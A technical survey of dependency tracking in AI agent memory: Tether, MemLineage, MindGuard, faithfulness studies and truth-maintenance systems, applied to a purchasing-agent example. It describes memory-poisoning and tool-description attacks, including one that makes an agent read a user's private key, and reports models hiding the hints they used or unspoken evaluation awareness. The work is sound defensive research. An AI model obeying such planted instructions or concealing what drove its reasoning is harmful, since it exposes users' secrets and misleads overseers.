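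*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Tether, a system in which the agent's memory software instead records the links from ordinary conversation. Tether is for agents that verify objects such as software packages and remember the verdicts to avoid repeating slow or expensive checks. In the paper's example, a library uses a machine-learning model signed with a cryptographic key. A user pastes a document describing these relations, and the agent checks all three objects, which pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key's owner has revoked it. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory contains a verdict that the library passed, which was true at the time, but neither the request nor the verdict mentions the key.

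When an agent reaches a verdict, it can usually see what the verdict rests on, because the user has just pasted that material or the software has just retrieved it. If some of the material later fails, the agent usually can't see which verdicts rest on it. Tether is built on this difference, so the links should be recorded with the verdict and followed later.

The memory consists of short records, each stating one fact. Some are check records, which hold the verification tool's verdict on one exact version of an object: true if it passed, false if it failed, and null if nothing has been established. Tether adds one field to these records, `derived_from`, which lists the exact versions of the other objects that the verdict depends on. After each session, a single model call reads the transcript and a small set of retrieved records, writes the new records, and fills in the field. The instructions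 for this add one paragraph to the prompt.

When the agent next consults its memory, Tether follows the `derived_from` links through the whole store, including records that the search did not retrieve. If a passing verdict depends, directly or through other objects, on a version that has failed or has no established verdict, Tether shows the verdict to the agent as null. It does the same if any of those objects has a newer version on record. The agent sees only an unsettled verdict, not the links, and runs the check again. Following the links takes about a tenth of a millisecond and no model call, but writing them increases the tokens used for writing memories by 21%.

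Tether recomputes these withdrawals at each read and never saves them. When Wang and colleagues saved them, the agent published more failing objects because later writing steps treated the saved nulls as reported values. It was also less safe to leave the verdicts unchanged and show the agent the records behind them.

For the purchasing agent, `derived_from` would link D3 to b1 and withdraw the waiver as soon as b1 failed. It would also withdraw D1, even if the record listed b5 as well, because Tether treats every listed item as necessary and cannot express "either b1 or b5". The agent would then reconsider the order and find that the registry entry was enough. Such a withdrawal does little harm when the decision is easy to recheck, but more when it means stopping a shipment.

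### What happened on FALLOUT

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a generator of long simulated work histories in software, research and manufacturing. Each object in a history passes only if its own condition holds and everything it depends on passes. A simulated user that isn't told what the experiment tests mentions relations between objects in pasted documents and reports failures in advisories that name only the failed object. Each failure comes at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines. An agent without memory recorded every history once, so that all the memory systems worked from the same conversations. The main test had 60 simulated worlds and 2,903 objects that users asked the agent to publish. One model, gpt-6-luna, played all the roles.

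The most informative cases are objects that fail because of something upstream. With the same memory but no `derived_from` links, the agent published 844 of 1,364 such objects, or 62%. The share rose from 55% when the failure was one link away to 71% when it was three or more links away. With Tether, the agent published four of them, or 0.3%. Tether also needed 2.54 checks per request, 37% fewer than the 4.05 needed to verify everything.

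| Memory | Failing objects published, failure upstream | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None: check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Same memory without links | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem, which links related notes | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti, which stores facts in a graph with dates | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Global flush | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Global flush is the simplest alternative to Tether and the most important one for it to beat. It keeps no links and withdraws every passing verdict older than the latest failure. It was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks, because the agent had to verify nearly every unaffected object again. The gap would probably be wider in practice. FALLOUT's failures come late and close together, whereas failures in a working system keep occurring, and if each one discarded all earlier passing verdicts, the agent would end up checking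 almost everything. For the purchasing agent, a global flush would mean reopening all three decisions because of b1.

Giving the agent more to read did not make the links unnecessary. When the model could see the entire memory while writing and deciding, it still published 25% of the objects that had an upstream failure. A-Mem showed the agent the failed object in more than 99% of the relevant cases, but the agent stayed fairly safe mainly by rechecking most things.

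Tether's results depend on the model that writes the memory. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote the memory and made the decisions, it published 84% of objects with an upstream failure without links and 11% with them. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the share fell from 78% to 30%. About half of its remaining errors came from missing links, and the other half from failures it had never recorded. When the requested object had itself failed, that model was less safe with Tether, publishing 24% of such objects compared with 9% without it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash captured 99.5% of the links and published 0.6% of objects with an upstream failure, compared with 20% without links.

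A smaller test used 24 real security advisories for software written in Go. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, Tether prevented every unsafe publication downstream, while the memory without links allowed 62% of them. When the user mentioned the advisory only in passing, neither memory recorded most of the failures. Tether still allowed no unsafe publications downstream, because a newer version of each faulty module was already on record. With the rule about newer versions switched off, it allowed 54%.

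All these failures came from stale premises. Every record was accurate when the agent wrote it, and the experiments had no attacker. Nobody issues an advisory about a planted belief such as b1, so somebody has to discover the forgery before any link can help. Tether also takes its links from what people and documents state in conversation, so anyone who can plant a belief could try to plant a false statement about dependencies.

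### When the reasons arrive in another session

In the main test, users stated the relations in the same message that asked for the verdict. Real paperwork is less tidy, so Wang and colleagues made a version of FALLOUT in which the relations could arrive in a separate session, before or after the verdict.

| When the relations arrived | Edge recall | Failing objects published, failure upstream |
|---|---|---|
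| With the verdict | 1.000 | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 0.840 | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 0.658 | 22.1% |

With the memory without links, the agent published between 58% and 63% in all three cases, so Tether still helped. Every link Tether recorded was true, and nearly all the harm came from links it missed. The agent published one failing object out of 370 when the recorded chain was complete, and 40 out of 81 when a link was missing.

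When the relations came before the verdict, the writing step recorded all 274 links whose supporting fact was among the records retrieved for it, and none of the 52 whose fact was not. When the relations came afterwards, the verdict was already in the store and the model had to amend it. It did so for 162 of the 236 links whose verdict it could see, and usually saved the rest only as separate facts. Storing links as their own records, instead of as a field of the verdict, would remove the need to amend the verdict. The purchasing agent would face an equivalent problem if it placed the order in one session and explained its reasons in the next.

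With A-Mem and Graphiti, the rate of failing publications was only 2% to 3% in these tests, but the agent checked more than 90% of objects. Wang and colleagues conclude that when links are incomplete, an agent that must avoid every failing publication should verify everything.

### The cost of a missing link and of a false one

Wang and colleagues also removed links at random from Tether's nearly complete record. When they dropped 5%, 10% and 20% of the links, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2%, respectively, of the objects that had an upstream failure.

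Missing links affect long chains most, because a single one cuts off everything beyond it. If a tracker records each link with 95% probability and the losses are independent, a four-link chain survives intact with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. In the other 19% of chains, a failure at the start would not be traced to the end. Without links, the agent published 71% of failing objects three or more steps away, so at that rate it would publish roughly 13% of failing objects at the end of four-link chains. The losses would not really be independent, because a model that overlooks a document loses all the links stated in it. For the same average recall, more chains would therefore survive intact, but the broken ones would have larger gaps.

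False links did much less damage. When Wang and colleagues added about one false link for every five real ones, the share of unsafe publications stayed at 0.2% to 0.3%, while checks per unaffected object doubled from 0.15 to 0.30. Chen and colleagues similarly say that declaring too many inputs in PlanFence can only cause extra replanning or blocked actions, whereas changes to an undeclared input go unchecked. A tracker for a purchasing agent should therefore generally record doubtful links, as long as rechecking takes little effort. If the number of checks is limited, false links can delay sound decisions.

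Recall alone does not determine how much harm missing links do. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and saved conclusions based on rules such as "at least two of these four". A separate model call listed the memories that supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, the resulting links led from a corrected fact to only about half of the conclusions that formally depended on it, but at every chain length they reached 95% to 100% of the conclusions that were actually wrong. A random graph with the same number of links, recall and precision reached only about two thirds of the wrong conclusions.

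The model's list did well because it nearly always contained what Chae and colleagues call a certificate, a set of inputs that forces the conclusion whatever the other inputs are. For D1, b1 and b2 form a certificate, so the order stands as long as both beliefs do, and the record can omit b5. If the agent drops b1, it decides again with all its current beliefs in view and finds the registry entry. But omitting b5 works only if the agent does decide again. An operator who only read the graph would see D1 resting on a forged audit and might cancel a sound order, so there is good reason to keep b5 in the record as "in view only".

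Recording only the beliefs that steered a decision is riskier. If the agent had cited both the audit and the registry, neither would count as steering D1, so the record would link D1 only to b2 and miss a forgery of both. In the simulation, links chosen this way were all correct, but they reached only 83% to 85% of the wrong conclusions.

A certificate can omit little when every input is necessary. This is true of FALLOUT, where an object passes only if everything beneath it passes, and of chains of lookups where each answer supplies the next question. Chae and colleagues tested such lookups on a public benchmark and found that correcting an early fact changed 94% to 100% of the stored answers that depended on it. D2 also needs every belief it rests on, so if the record omits its link from b3, Southgate will stay rejected even after cutting its delivery time.

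## Finding dependencies that the agent does not declare

The record for D1 includes the agent's reliance on the audit only because the agent wrote "approved on audit" before it placed the order. If it had called the ordering tool without writing that note, the software would have logged only that five beliefs were in view. A language model computes its output from the whole prompt, and no step in that computation labels a sentence as a premise. Any undeclared link stronger than exposure therefore has to be estimated, and the evidence can come from four places.

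| Source of the estimate | What it observes | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in context | Which beliefs the prompt contained | Almost none | Links decisions to beliefs they did not use |
| The agent's own account | The grounds that the agent states | A little more text | Leaves out some influences and names some false ones |
| A second model | How well each belief fits the decision | One more model call | Cannot tell which of two fitting beliefs the agent used |
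| The model's internals | Activity inside the model as it decides | Access to the model itself | May show what the model read, not what it acted on |

### Counting everything in context as used

Linking a decision to every belief in the prompt requires only the log. Apart from beliefs held in the model's weights, nothing outside the prompt can influence the output, so this method misses a link only when the log is incomplete. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) reports an attack that succeeded because of such a gap. Its memory system, MemLineage, can link each new memory to whatever the agent last retrieved. In one test, the agent wrote a memory that came from an untrusted source, but the system had no retrieval on record. It therefore gave the new memory no parent and treated it as trusted, and the attacker's action went through.

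The false links are a bigger problem. The Northfield case has nine false links and six true ones, and the number of false links grows as the agent writes new notes from old ones. Suppose one memory in twenty derives from a suspect web page, and the agent writes each new note with ten randomly chosen memories in view. The chance that none of the ten derives from the page is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of the new notes would be marked as suspect too. Real retrieval favours related memories, so the suspect label would probably spread fastest among the notes about Northfield and its competitors.

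Ouyang and Hou also measured how this affects an agent's work, using 13 legitimate actions, such as paying a bill, in which the context mixed trusted and untrusted material. A rule that treated the whole context as untrusted blocked all 13. A rule that checked the source of each parameter, such as a payment's recipient, allowed nine to be completed and still blocked every value that the attacker had supplied. However, the test supplied the correct source for each parameter, and a working system may not have that information.

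### Asking the agent to cite its grounds

An agent can narrow the list itself by citing the beliefs behind each decision. Researchers have mostly tested this on systems that retrieve documents, add them to the prompt and cite them in the answer. Agents use retrieved memories in the same way. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the answer, and faithful if the answer causally depended on that document. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to mention the city. That citation is unfaithful even if the document supports the answer.

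Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a citation moves to the wrong source. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a question and five passages, and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the model's answer, added them to the end of a passage that sentence had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still in the prompt.

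The four planted words moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates need no correction for chance because the model ran without randomness, so it would again leave the passage uncited if the four words were removed. The rates measure how often a small overlap in wording can redirect a citation. The share of citations that were false without any planted words could be higher or lower.

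A moved citation adds a false link to the dependency graph and removes a true one. If a page about Northfield repeats the phrase "nine weeks to deliver", an agent that turns down Southgate might cite that page instead of b3. A later correction to b3 would then never reach D2.

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, though the experiment could only detect improvements of about seven percentage points or more.

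### Reading the agent's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and that text may mention beliefs that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. In that test, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

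Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. That happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of added text. Young then used two automated methods to check whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

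| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
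| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The first row matters most for an agent with memory, because its stored notes are largely its own earlier conclusions. By Sonnet's count, nearly two thirds of the answers that followed a supposed earlier answer did not acknowledge it. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the share was more than four fifths. An agent that skips Northfield's second inspection because of its own note about the first may well give a different reason.

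An agent may also fail to mention a belief that looks helpful. Young describes an earlier experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A planted belief such as b1 would look like useful information, so the agent might not mention it.

The rates depend heavily on the study's design. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the one in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Planted hints are also an artificial test, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmarks without them, less often in reasoning models than in others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether the answer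 follows them, and reports that how much the written steps determine the answer varies with the difficulty of the task. An operator therefore cannot measure the rate on simple purchases and assume that it holds for complicated ones.

The operator should store the agent's reasoning, if available, as well as its final explanation. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

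Newer models may reveal less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models need fewer written steps, a tracker that reads those steps will find fewer dependencies.

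### Asking a second model to judge

A separate model can read the beliefs and the decision and estimate how much each belief contributed. In MemLineage, an optional judge model scores each earlier memory from 0 to 1 for its influence on a new memory, which takes one small model call per write. Operators can use this method even when they rent the agent's model from a provider and cannot inspect its internals.

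The judge works only from text, so if the agent places the order without giving a reason, the judge has no evidence of whether the agent used the audit or the registry entry. Either would justify approving Northfield, so the judge would probably give both a high score. Those scores would correctly reflect that each belief independently supports D1, but they would be weak evidence of which one the agent relied on. The method should do better on D2, because the delivery time and the deadline together explain the rejection and the other three beliefs do not.

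Young's two sets of figures show how much the result can depend on the judge. On the professor hint, Sonnet found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while the keyword search and panel found it in 97.3% of the same cases. Part of the gap arises because Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the keyword search accepted any mention and passed only the remaining cases to the panel. This difference in standards cannot explain everything, because on the metadata hint Sonnet found more acknowledgement than the supposedly more lenient method. Young did not compare either method with human labels, so it is unclear which is closer to the truth.

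A judge can also be attacked through the text it scores, which may contain instructions to give a low score. MemLineage wraps that text as data, limits its length, and tells the judge not to follow any instructions in it. Ouyang and Hou say this reduces the risk without removing it. If the judge's service times out, MemLineage gives the link a low weight. This makes the system less likely to pass on a warning, so a high weight seems safer, though Ouyang and Hou describe the low one as the safe choice.

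### What attention can show

An operator who runs the model can look at its internal activity instead. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, it uses an operation called attention, which gives the tokens so far weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and mixes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. The model repeats this in dozens of layers, each with many parallel units called heads. Heavy weight on the tokens of b1 while the model writes "skip the inspection" is some evidence that the model drew on b1.

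Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, use attention to catch attacks hidden in the descriptions of an agent's tools, all of which the agent reads before it chooses one. In their example, an attacker registers a tool whose description tells the agent to read the user's private login key before creating a directory. The user asks for a new directory, and the agent calls a legitimate file-reading tool on the key. It never calls the attacker's tool, so the record of calls contains no trace of it. Their system, MindGuard, looks for the influence in five steps:

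1. It divides the text into the vertices of a graph. The sources are the user's request, each tool description and the result of each earlier call. The targets are the name of the tool that the agent calls and the arguments it passes.
2. It combines the attention from all layers into one table, giving most weight to the middle layers, which earlier research associates with meaning and inference.
3. It removes attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention while contributing little meaning. To find them, MindGuard takes the 80 input tokens that received the most attention and discards those whose attention came almost evenly from every part of the output.
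4. It calculates the weight of each edge by squaring the attention scores between the source's tokens and the target's tokens and adding them up. Squaring keeps many tiny scores from outweighing one large one. A hundred scores of 0.01 add up to 1, twice as much as a single score of 0.5, but their squares add up to only 0.01, against 0.25.
5. For each tool that the agent did not call, it divides the weight of that tool's edge by the combined weight of the edges from the user's request and the called tool's description. If the result exceeds a threshold, MindGuard flags the call and names the uncalled tool as the culprit.

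Suppose the edges into the file-reading call have weights of 0.48 from the attacker's tool, 0.20 from the user's request and 0.30 from the file-reading tool's description. The ratio is 0.48 / (0.20 + 0.30), or 0.96, so MindGuard would flag the call at a threshold of 0.9.

MindGuard detected poisoned calls with an average precision of 94% to 99% across seven model configurations. Average precision summarises how well a detector ranks real attacks above harmless cases over all thresholds. MindGuard identified the right tool in 95% to 100% of the attacks it detected. It added less than a second and no extra tokens.

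The detection figures come from a comparison with prompts that contained no poisoned text. A dependency tracker has the harder task of separating beliefs that influenced a decision from beliefs that were merely in the context. When the comparison instead used calls in which the model had seen the poisoned description and ignored it, MindGuard's average precision ranged from 82% to 98%. For Qwen3-8b, a threshold of 0.5 caught 97.1% of attacks but also flagged 13.1% of the calls in which the model had ignored the poison. A threshold of 0.9 flagged only 0.9% of those calls and still caught 91.2% of attacks.

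MindGuard's final step would not work for beliefs. It assumes that a tool the agent does not call should have little influence on the call, whereas a retrieved belief is put in the prompt to influence the decision. A tracker could still use the edge weights, but the experiments tested whether an unusually large weight pointed to the attacker's tool, not whether the weights of legitimate sources matched their actual influence.

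### Whether attention shows causation

Researchers disagree about how far attention explains a model's output, and MindGuard's developers cite papers on both sides, *Attention Is Not Explanation* and *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*. Attention shows where the model took information from, but later layers may ignore or cancel that information. Attention can also miss indirect influence. If b1 leads the agent to write "approved on audit" before it places the order, the model may attend mainly to that note when generating the order, and hardly at all to b1.

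Wang and colleagues accept that attention is not strictly causal and do not guarantee detection. They cite evidence that a single head can be manipulated without changing the output, but argue that an attacker would find it hard to steer a decision while keeping attention low across all layers and heads. Two subtler attacks they tried on Qwen3-8b in its reasoning mode leave some doubt about this. One told the agent to add 25 to the longitude of a driving destination. The ratios were 0.51 and 0.38, so a threshold of 0.9 would miss both attacks. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch them, but would also flag 30% of the calls in which the model had ignored poisoned text and 8.2% of calls made from clean prompts.

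### Gradients, patching and translated activations

A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses gradients to compare how strongly an answer depends on the prompt and on the written reasoning. It also uses masks that stop the model from attending to one of the two, so that the answer can draw only on the other. A tracker could use these methods to judge when not to trust the agent's account. If D3 depends mostly on the prompt directly, links taken from the written reasoning are likely to be incomplete. However, gradients can miss dependencies when a decision is overdetermined. A slight change to either the audit or the registry entry might make almost no difference to the order, so both could score low.

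Activation patching copies activations, a model's internal values, from one run into another to see whether the output changes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses it to find the components that drive citations, then adjusts them to produce missing citations and suppress spurious ones. Because patching changes the computation, it provides causal evidence that attention scores alone cannot. But it takes extra runs for each decision, so it suits an investigation better than routine logging.

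Other tools are designed to describe a model's internal state in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. It does not directly reward a faithful description, though the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so.

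In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a simpler tool that uses averaged gradients to identify the concepts active in a model's middle layers. The new version improves the readings mainly by discarding positions in the text that give very noisy gradients.

With tools like these, an investigator might find that a representation of the audit was active in the model when it waived the inspection, even though its explanation did not mention the audit. That would be better evidence that the decision depended on the audit than exposure to it alone, but the model could have considered the audit and decided on other grounds. Lindsey nevertheless considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because written reasoning may come to reveal less of what a model is thinking.

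### Turning estimates into links

An estimate such as "b1 probably contributed a lot" has to become a link before anyone can trace it. MemLineage does this by giving each link a weight from 0 to 1. It can set the weight to 1 for every memory in view, use the score from a second model, or add up the attention between the old memory and the new text.

Each memory also carries a label for how far to distrust it, from 0 for trusted material, such as the user's own instructions, to 3 for external material, such as a web page. A new memory *c* gets its label from its parents, the memories it came from:

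label(*c*) = the highest label(*p*) among parents *p* with *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

Here *w*(*p*, *c*) is the weight of the link and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. If b1 came from a web page and its link to the note "approved on audit" has a weight of 0.9, the note gets a label of 3 at any threshold below 0.9. Anything that the agent derives from the note gets the same label if the weight of its own link is above τ. A link at or below the threshold does not pass on the label, so raising the threshold makes the system less cautious.

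Ouyang and Hou illustrate this with a judge whose scores fall at every step. The link at step *K* has the weight

*w*ₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᴷ⁻¹

which gives 0.9, 0.63, 0.441, 0.309 and 0.216 for the first five steps. Because the last link is the weakest, it decides whether the label reaches the end of the chain.

| Steps in the chain | Weight of the last link | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
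| 1 | 0.900 | Label arrives | Label arrives | Label arrives |
| 2 | 0.630 | Label arrives | Label arrives | Label arrives |
| 3 | 0.441 | Label arrives | Label arrives | Label lost |
| 5 | 0.216 | Label arrives | Label lost | Label lost |

Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of up to five steps. The arithmetic allows anything below 0.216, but they tested no value between 0.10 and 0.30, so 0.10 is the highest tested threshold that worked. They also assume that the scores fall along the chain. Each link joins a memory to the one written directly from it, so a real judge might not find the fifth summary less dependent on the fourth than the first was on the original.

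MemLineage's main results come from a deterministic test harness that runs fixed attacks without calling a language model. Three kinds of memory attack always succeeded in the harness without a defence, and none succeeded with MemLineage. But the harness gave every memory in view a weight of 1, so these results show only that the labels work when the system counts the whole context as used. A script supplied the judge's scores in the decay example, and Ouyang and Hou left the attention method for later work. They also ran a small test with live models, in which GPT-5.3-codex carried out the attacker's request in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

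Attackers can also exploit estimated weights. If none of a memory's links exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the memory as trusted. In the harness, an attack succeeded at a threshold of 0.30 when the untrusted source had a weight of 0.20 and trusted sources had higher weights. An attacker who plants b1 might therefore try to place it beside genuine records with similar content. A stricter setting, which counts any weight above zero, stopped that attack. Another setting refuses sensitive actions that rest on a memory with no recorded parent. It closed the gap left by missing retrieval records, but it also blocked a legitimate email that the user had asked the agent to send.

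When rechecking takes little effort, missing links do more harm than false ones, so the purchasing agent should keep a link to every belief in view rather than delete those below a threshold. It can store each link's estimated weight and the method that produced the estimate. An operator who learns that b1 is forged can then start with the decisions that have the heaviest links to it, and go on to those with lighter links if the stakes justify the time.

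## Tracing which decisions a corrupted belief supports

An operator who has learned that b1 is forged, and has a record of what rested on it, can follow the links forward to everything the agent derived from b1. The operator can then check which of those decisions have enough support without it. Suppose now that the agent cited both the audit and the registry entry when it approved Northfield, so that D1 is overdetermined. Suppose also that after D3 it saved a note saying that Northfield's deliveries need no inspection. The record then contains these links:

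| From | To |
|---|---|
| b1 | Approval note: "Northfield is approved" |
| b5 | Approval note |
| Approval note, b2 | D1: order from Northfield |
| b3, b4 | D2: turn down Southgate |
| b1 | D3: skip the inspection |
| D3 | Waiver note: "Northfield's deliveries need no inspection" |

### Following the links forward

Finding everything that lies downstream of b1 is a standard operation on graphs, called forward reachability:

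1. Put b1 on a list of items to process.
2. Take an item off the list and look up everything that the record links it to.
3. Flag each of those results, and add any newly flagged ones to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The procedure starts at b1 and reaches the approval note and D3. The approval note leads to D1, and D3 leads to the waiver note. The procedure never reaches D2. Because it processes each item only once, it finishes even if the record contains a loop, and its running time is proportional to the number of items and links. For a stale belief, the procedure starts from the outdated version.

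The search has to continue to the end of each chain. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 64 scenarios, where the task was to find which later steps in a case file would be affected if an earlier one were withdrawn. A search that looked only one link ahead found exactly the right steps in 13 scenarios. The full search did so in all 64, finding 198 dependent steps with no false positives. The researchers supplied the correct links, so this result shows how well the search works when the record has no errors.

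A language model can also do this search by reading. In the same test, GPT-4o was right in all 64 scenarios when given only the relevant chain, about 550 tokens long. When given the whole file of about 51,000 tokens, it was right in 61 and included one step too many in each of the other three. The graph search gives the same answer every time, and it took less than half a microsecond in conversations of up to 2,000 turns.

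Reachability gives the operator D1 and D3 to look at, but only D3 has lost its support.

### Doyle's labels

A decision remains supported only if its surviving beliefs are sufficient grounds for it. The rollback method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* uses a looser test, which requires only one of the decision's beliefs to survive. The forgery does not affect Northfield's low price, but the low price does not show that Northfield is an approved supplier.

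Doyle's truth maintenance system tracks sufficient sets by giving every statement one of two labels. A statement is *in* if the system has valid grounds for it and *out* otherwise. In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), De Kleer warns against confusing a lack of belief in a statement with belief in its negation. If b1 is *out*, the system has no valid grounds to say that Northfield passed an audit, but it has not concluded that Northfield failed one.

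Each justification has an inlist and an outlist. It is valid when everything on its inlist is in and everything on its outlist is out. A statement is in when at least one of its justifications is valid. The approval note has two justifications, one with b1 on its inlist and one with b5. D1 has one justification, which lists both b2 and the approval note.

When a label may have changed, the system has to reconsider everything downstream. *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* describes the steps for a newly added justification, and they work in much the same way when the operator withdraws b1:

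1. Label b1 out, and mark everything reachable from it as undecided. This covers both notes, D1 and D3.
2. Look for an undecided item with a justification that is valid on the strength of settled labels alone. The approval note has one, because b5 is in, so label it in.
3. Repeat. D1 is now in, because b2 and the approval note are both in.
4. When no more items qualify, label the rest out. D3 and the waiver note are left.

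Marking everything as undecided first prevents statements from supporting only each other. Suppose the agent rereads its waiver note when the second delivery arrives and records it as a further reason for D3. The note rests on D3, and D3 now rests on the note as well as on b1. If the system checked each item separately after losing b1, each would still have support from the other, and the system would keep both. Doyle's system requires *well-founded* support, meaning a chain of justifications that does not lead back to the statement itself. Neither item has such a chain without b1. Agents that write new notes from old ones can easily create these loops, so a tracker needs this rule.

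Outlists can represent a correction. An operator could record the registry justification as "b5 is in, and 'Northfield failed an audit' is out". Withdrawing b1 does not affect this justification, so the order stands. If the operator also adds the statement that Northfield failed an audit, the justification becomes invalid, the approval note goes out, and so does D1. The operator can therefore use the same record to answer both the absence question and the correction question, provided that somebody has recorded which findings override the registry.

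### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

Doyle's system describes one state of belief at a time. To see what would follow if b5 were forged instead, the operator has to change the labels and run the procedure again. De Kleer ran into this limitation while writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits. These programs have to compare many conflicting hypotheses about which component has failed.

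His assumption-based system stores the answers to all such questions in advance. It treats some statements as *assumptions* and derives everything else from them. Each statement's *label* lists the minimal sets of assumptions from which it follows, meaning that no set on the list contains another.

For the purchasing agent, the five beliefs are the assumptions, and each has a label containing only itself. To find a derived statement's label, the system takes a justification for it, picks one set from the label of every statement the justification requires, and merges these sets. It repeats this for every combination of sets and every justification, then discards any merged set that contains a smaller one or is known to be contradictory.

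The approval note follows from b1 alone or from b5 alone, so its label is {b1}, {b5}. D1 needs b2 and the approval note. Merging {b2} with each of the note's two sets gives {b1, b2} and {b2, b5}. The full results are:

| Item | Label | Sets left without b1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval note | {b1}, {b5} | {b5} |
| D1: order from Northfield | {b1, b2}, {b2, b5} | {b2, b5} |
| D2: turn down Southgate | {b3, b4} | {b3, b4} |
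| D3: skip the inspection | {b1} | None |
| Waiver note | {b1} | None |

D1 and D2 still have support without b1, and D3 has none. In general, if *L*(*D*) is the label of a decision and *C* is the set of corrupted beliefs, the decision keeps its support when

some set *E* in *L*(*D*) has no member in common with *C*.

This test for independent support also works when several beliefs are forged. If b1 and b5 are both forged, each of D1's sets contains a forged belief, so the order loses its support.

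Loops cause no problems here. If the agent cites the waiver note as a reason for D3, the label {b1} passes from D3 to the note and back without changing D3's label. When two statements support only each other, both have empty labels.

The labels also help while b1 is only under suspicion. The operator can check what would still be supported without b1 and leave the record unchanged, so nothing has to be restored if the investigation clears it. Similarly, for a justification that may have to be removed, de Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption to it and ruling out that assumption if necessary. Deleting the justification itself can be very slow, because the system may have to restore sets that it had discarded as contradictory.

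Choosing the wrong assumptions can make grounds look independent when they are not. Suppose the agent had taken both b1 and b5 from one web page, *p*, instead of checking the registry. If the tracker treats the two beliefs as separate starting points, D1 still appears supported if either one is lost. If it treats the page as the starting point, D1's label is {*p*, b2}, and D1 loses its support when the page turns out to be unreliable. The tracker should therefore trace beliefs back to their sources before counting any of them as independent.

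### The same calculation in a database

Database researchers arrived at an equivalent method by studying query results. The *provenance* of a row in a query result is the input rows it came from and how the query combined them. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) represents this as a polynomial with one variable for each input row. Multiplication means the query used rows together, and addition means it had alternative ways to reach the result. A row that is not in the database is represented by 0.

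If we treat beliefs as input rows and decisions as results, the three decisions become:

- D1 = b2 × (b1 + b5)
- D2 = b3 × b4
- D3 = b1

Multiplying out the first line gives b1b2 + b2b5, and its two terms are the two sets in de Kleer's label for D1. To remove the forged audit, set b1 to 0 and every other belief to 1:

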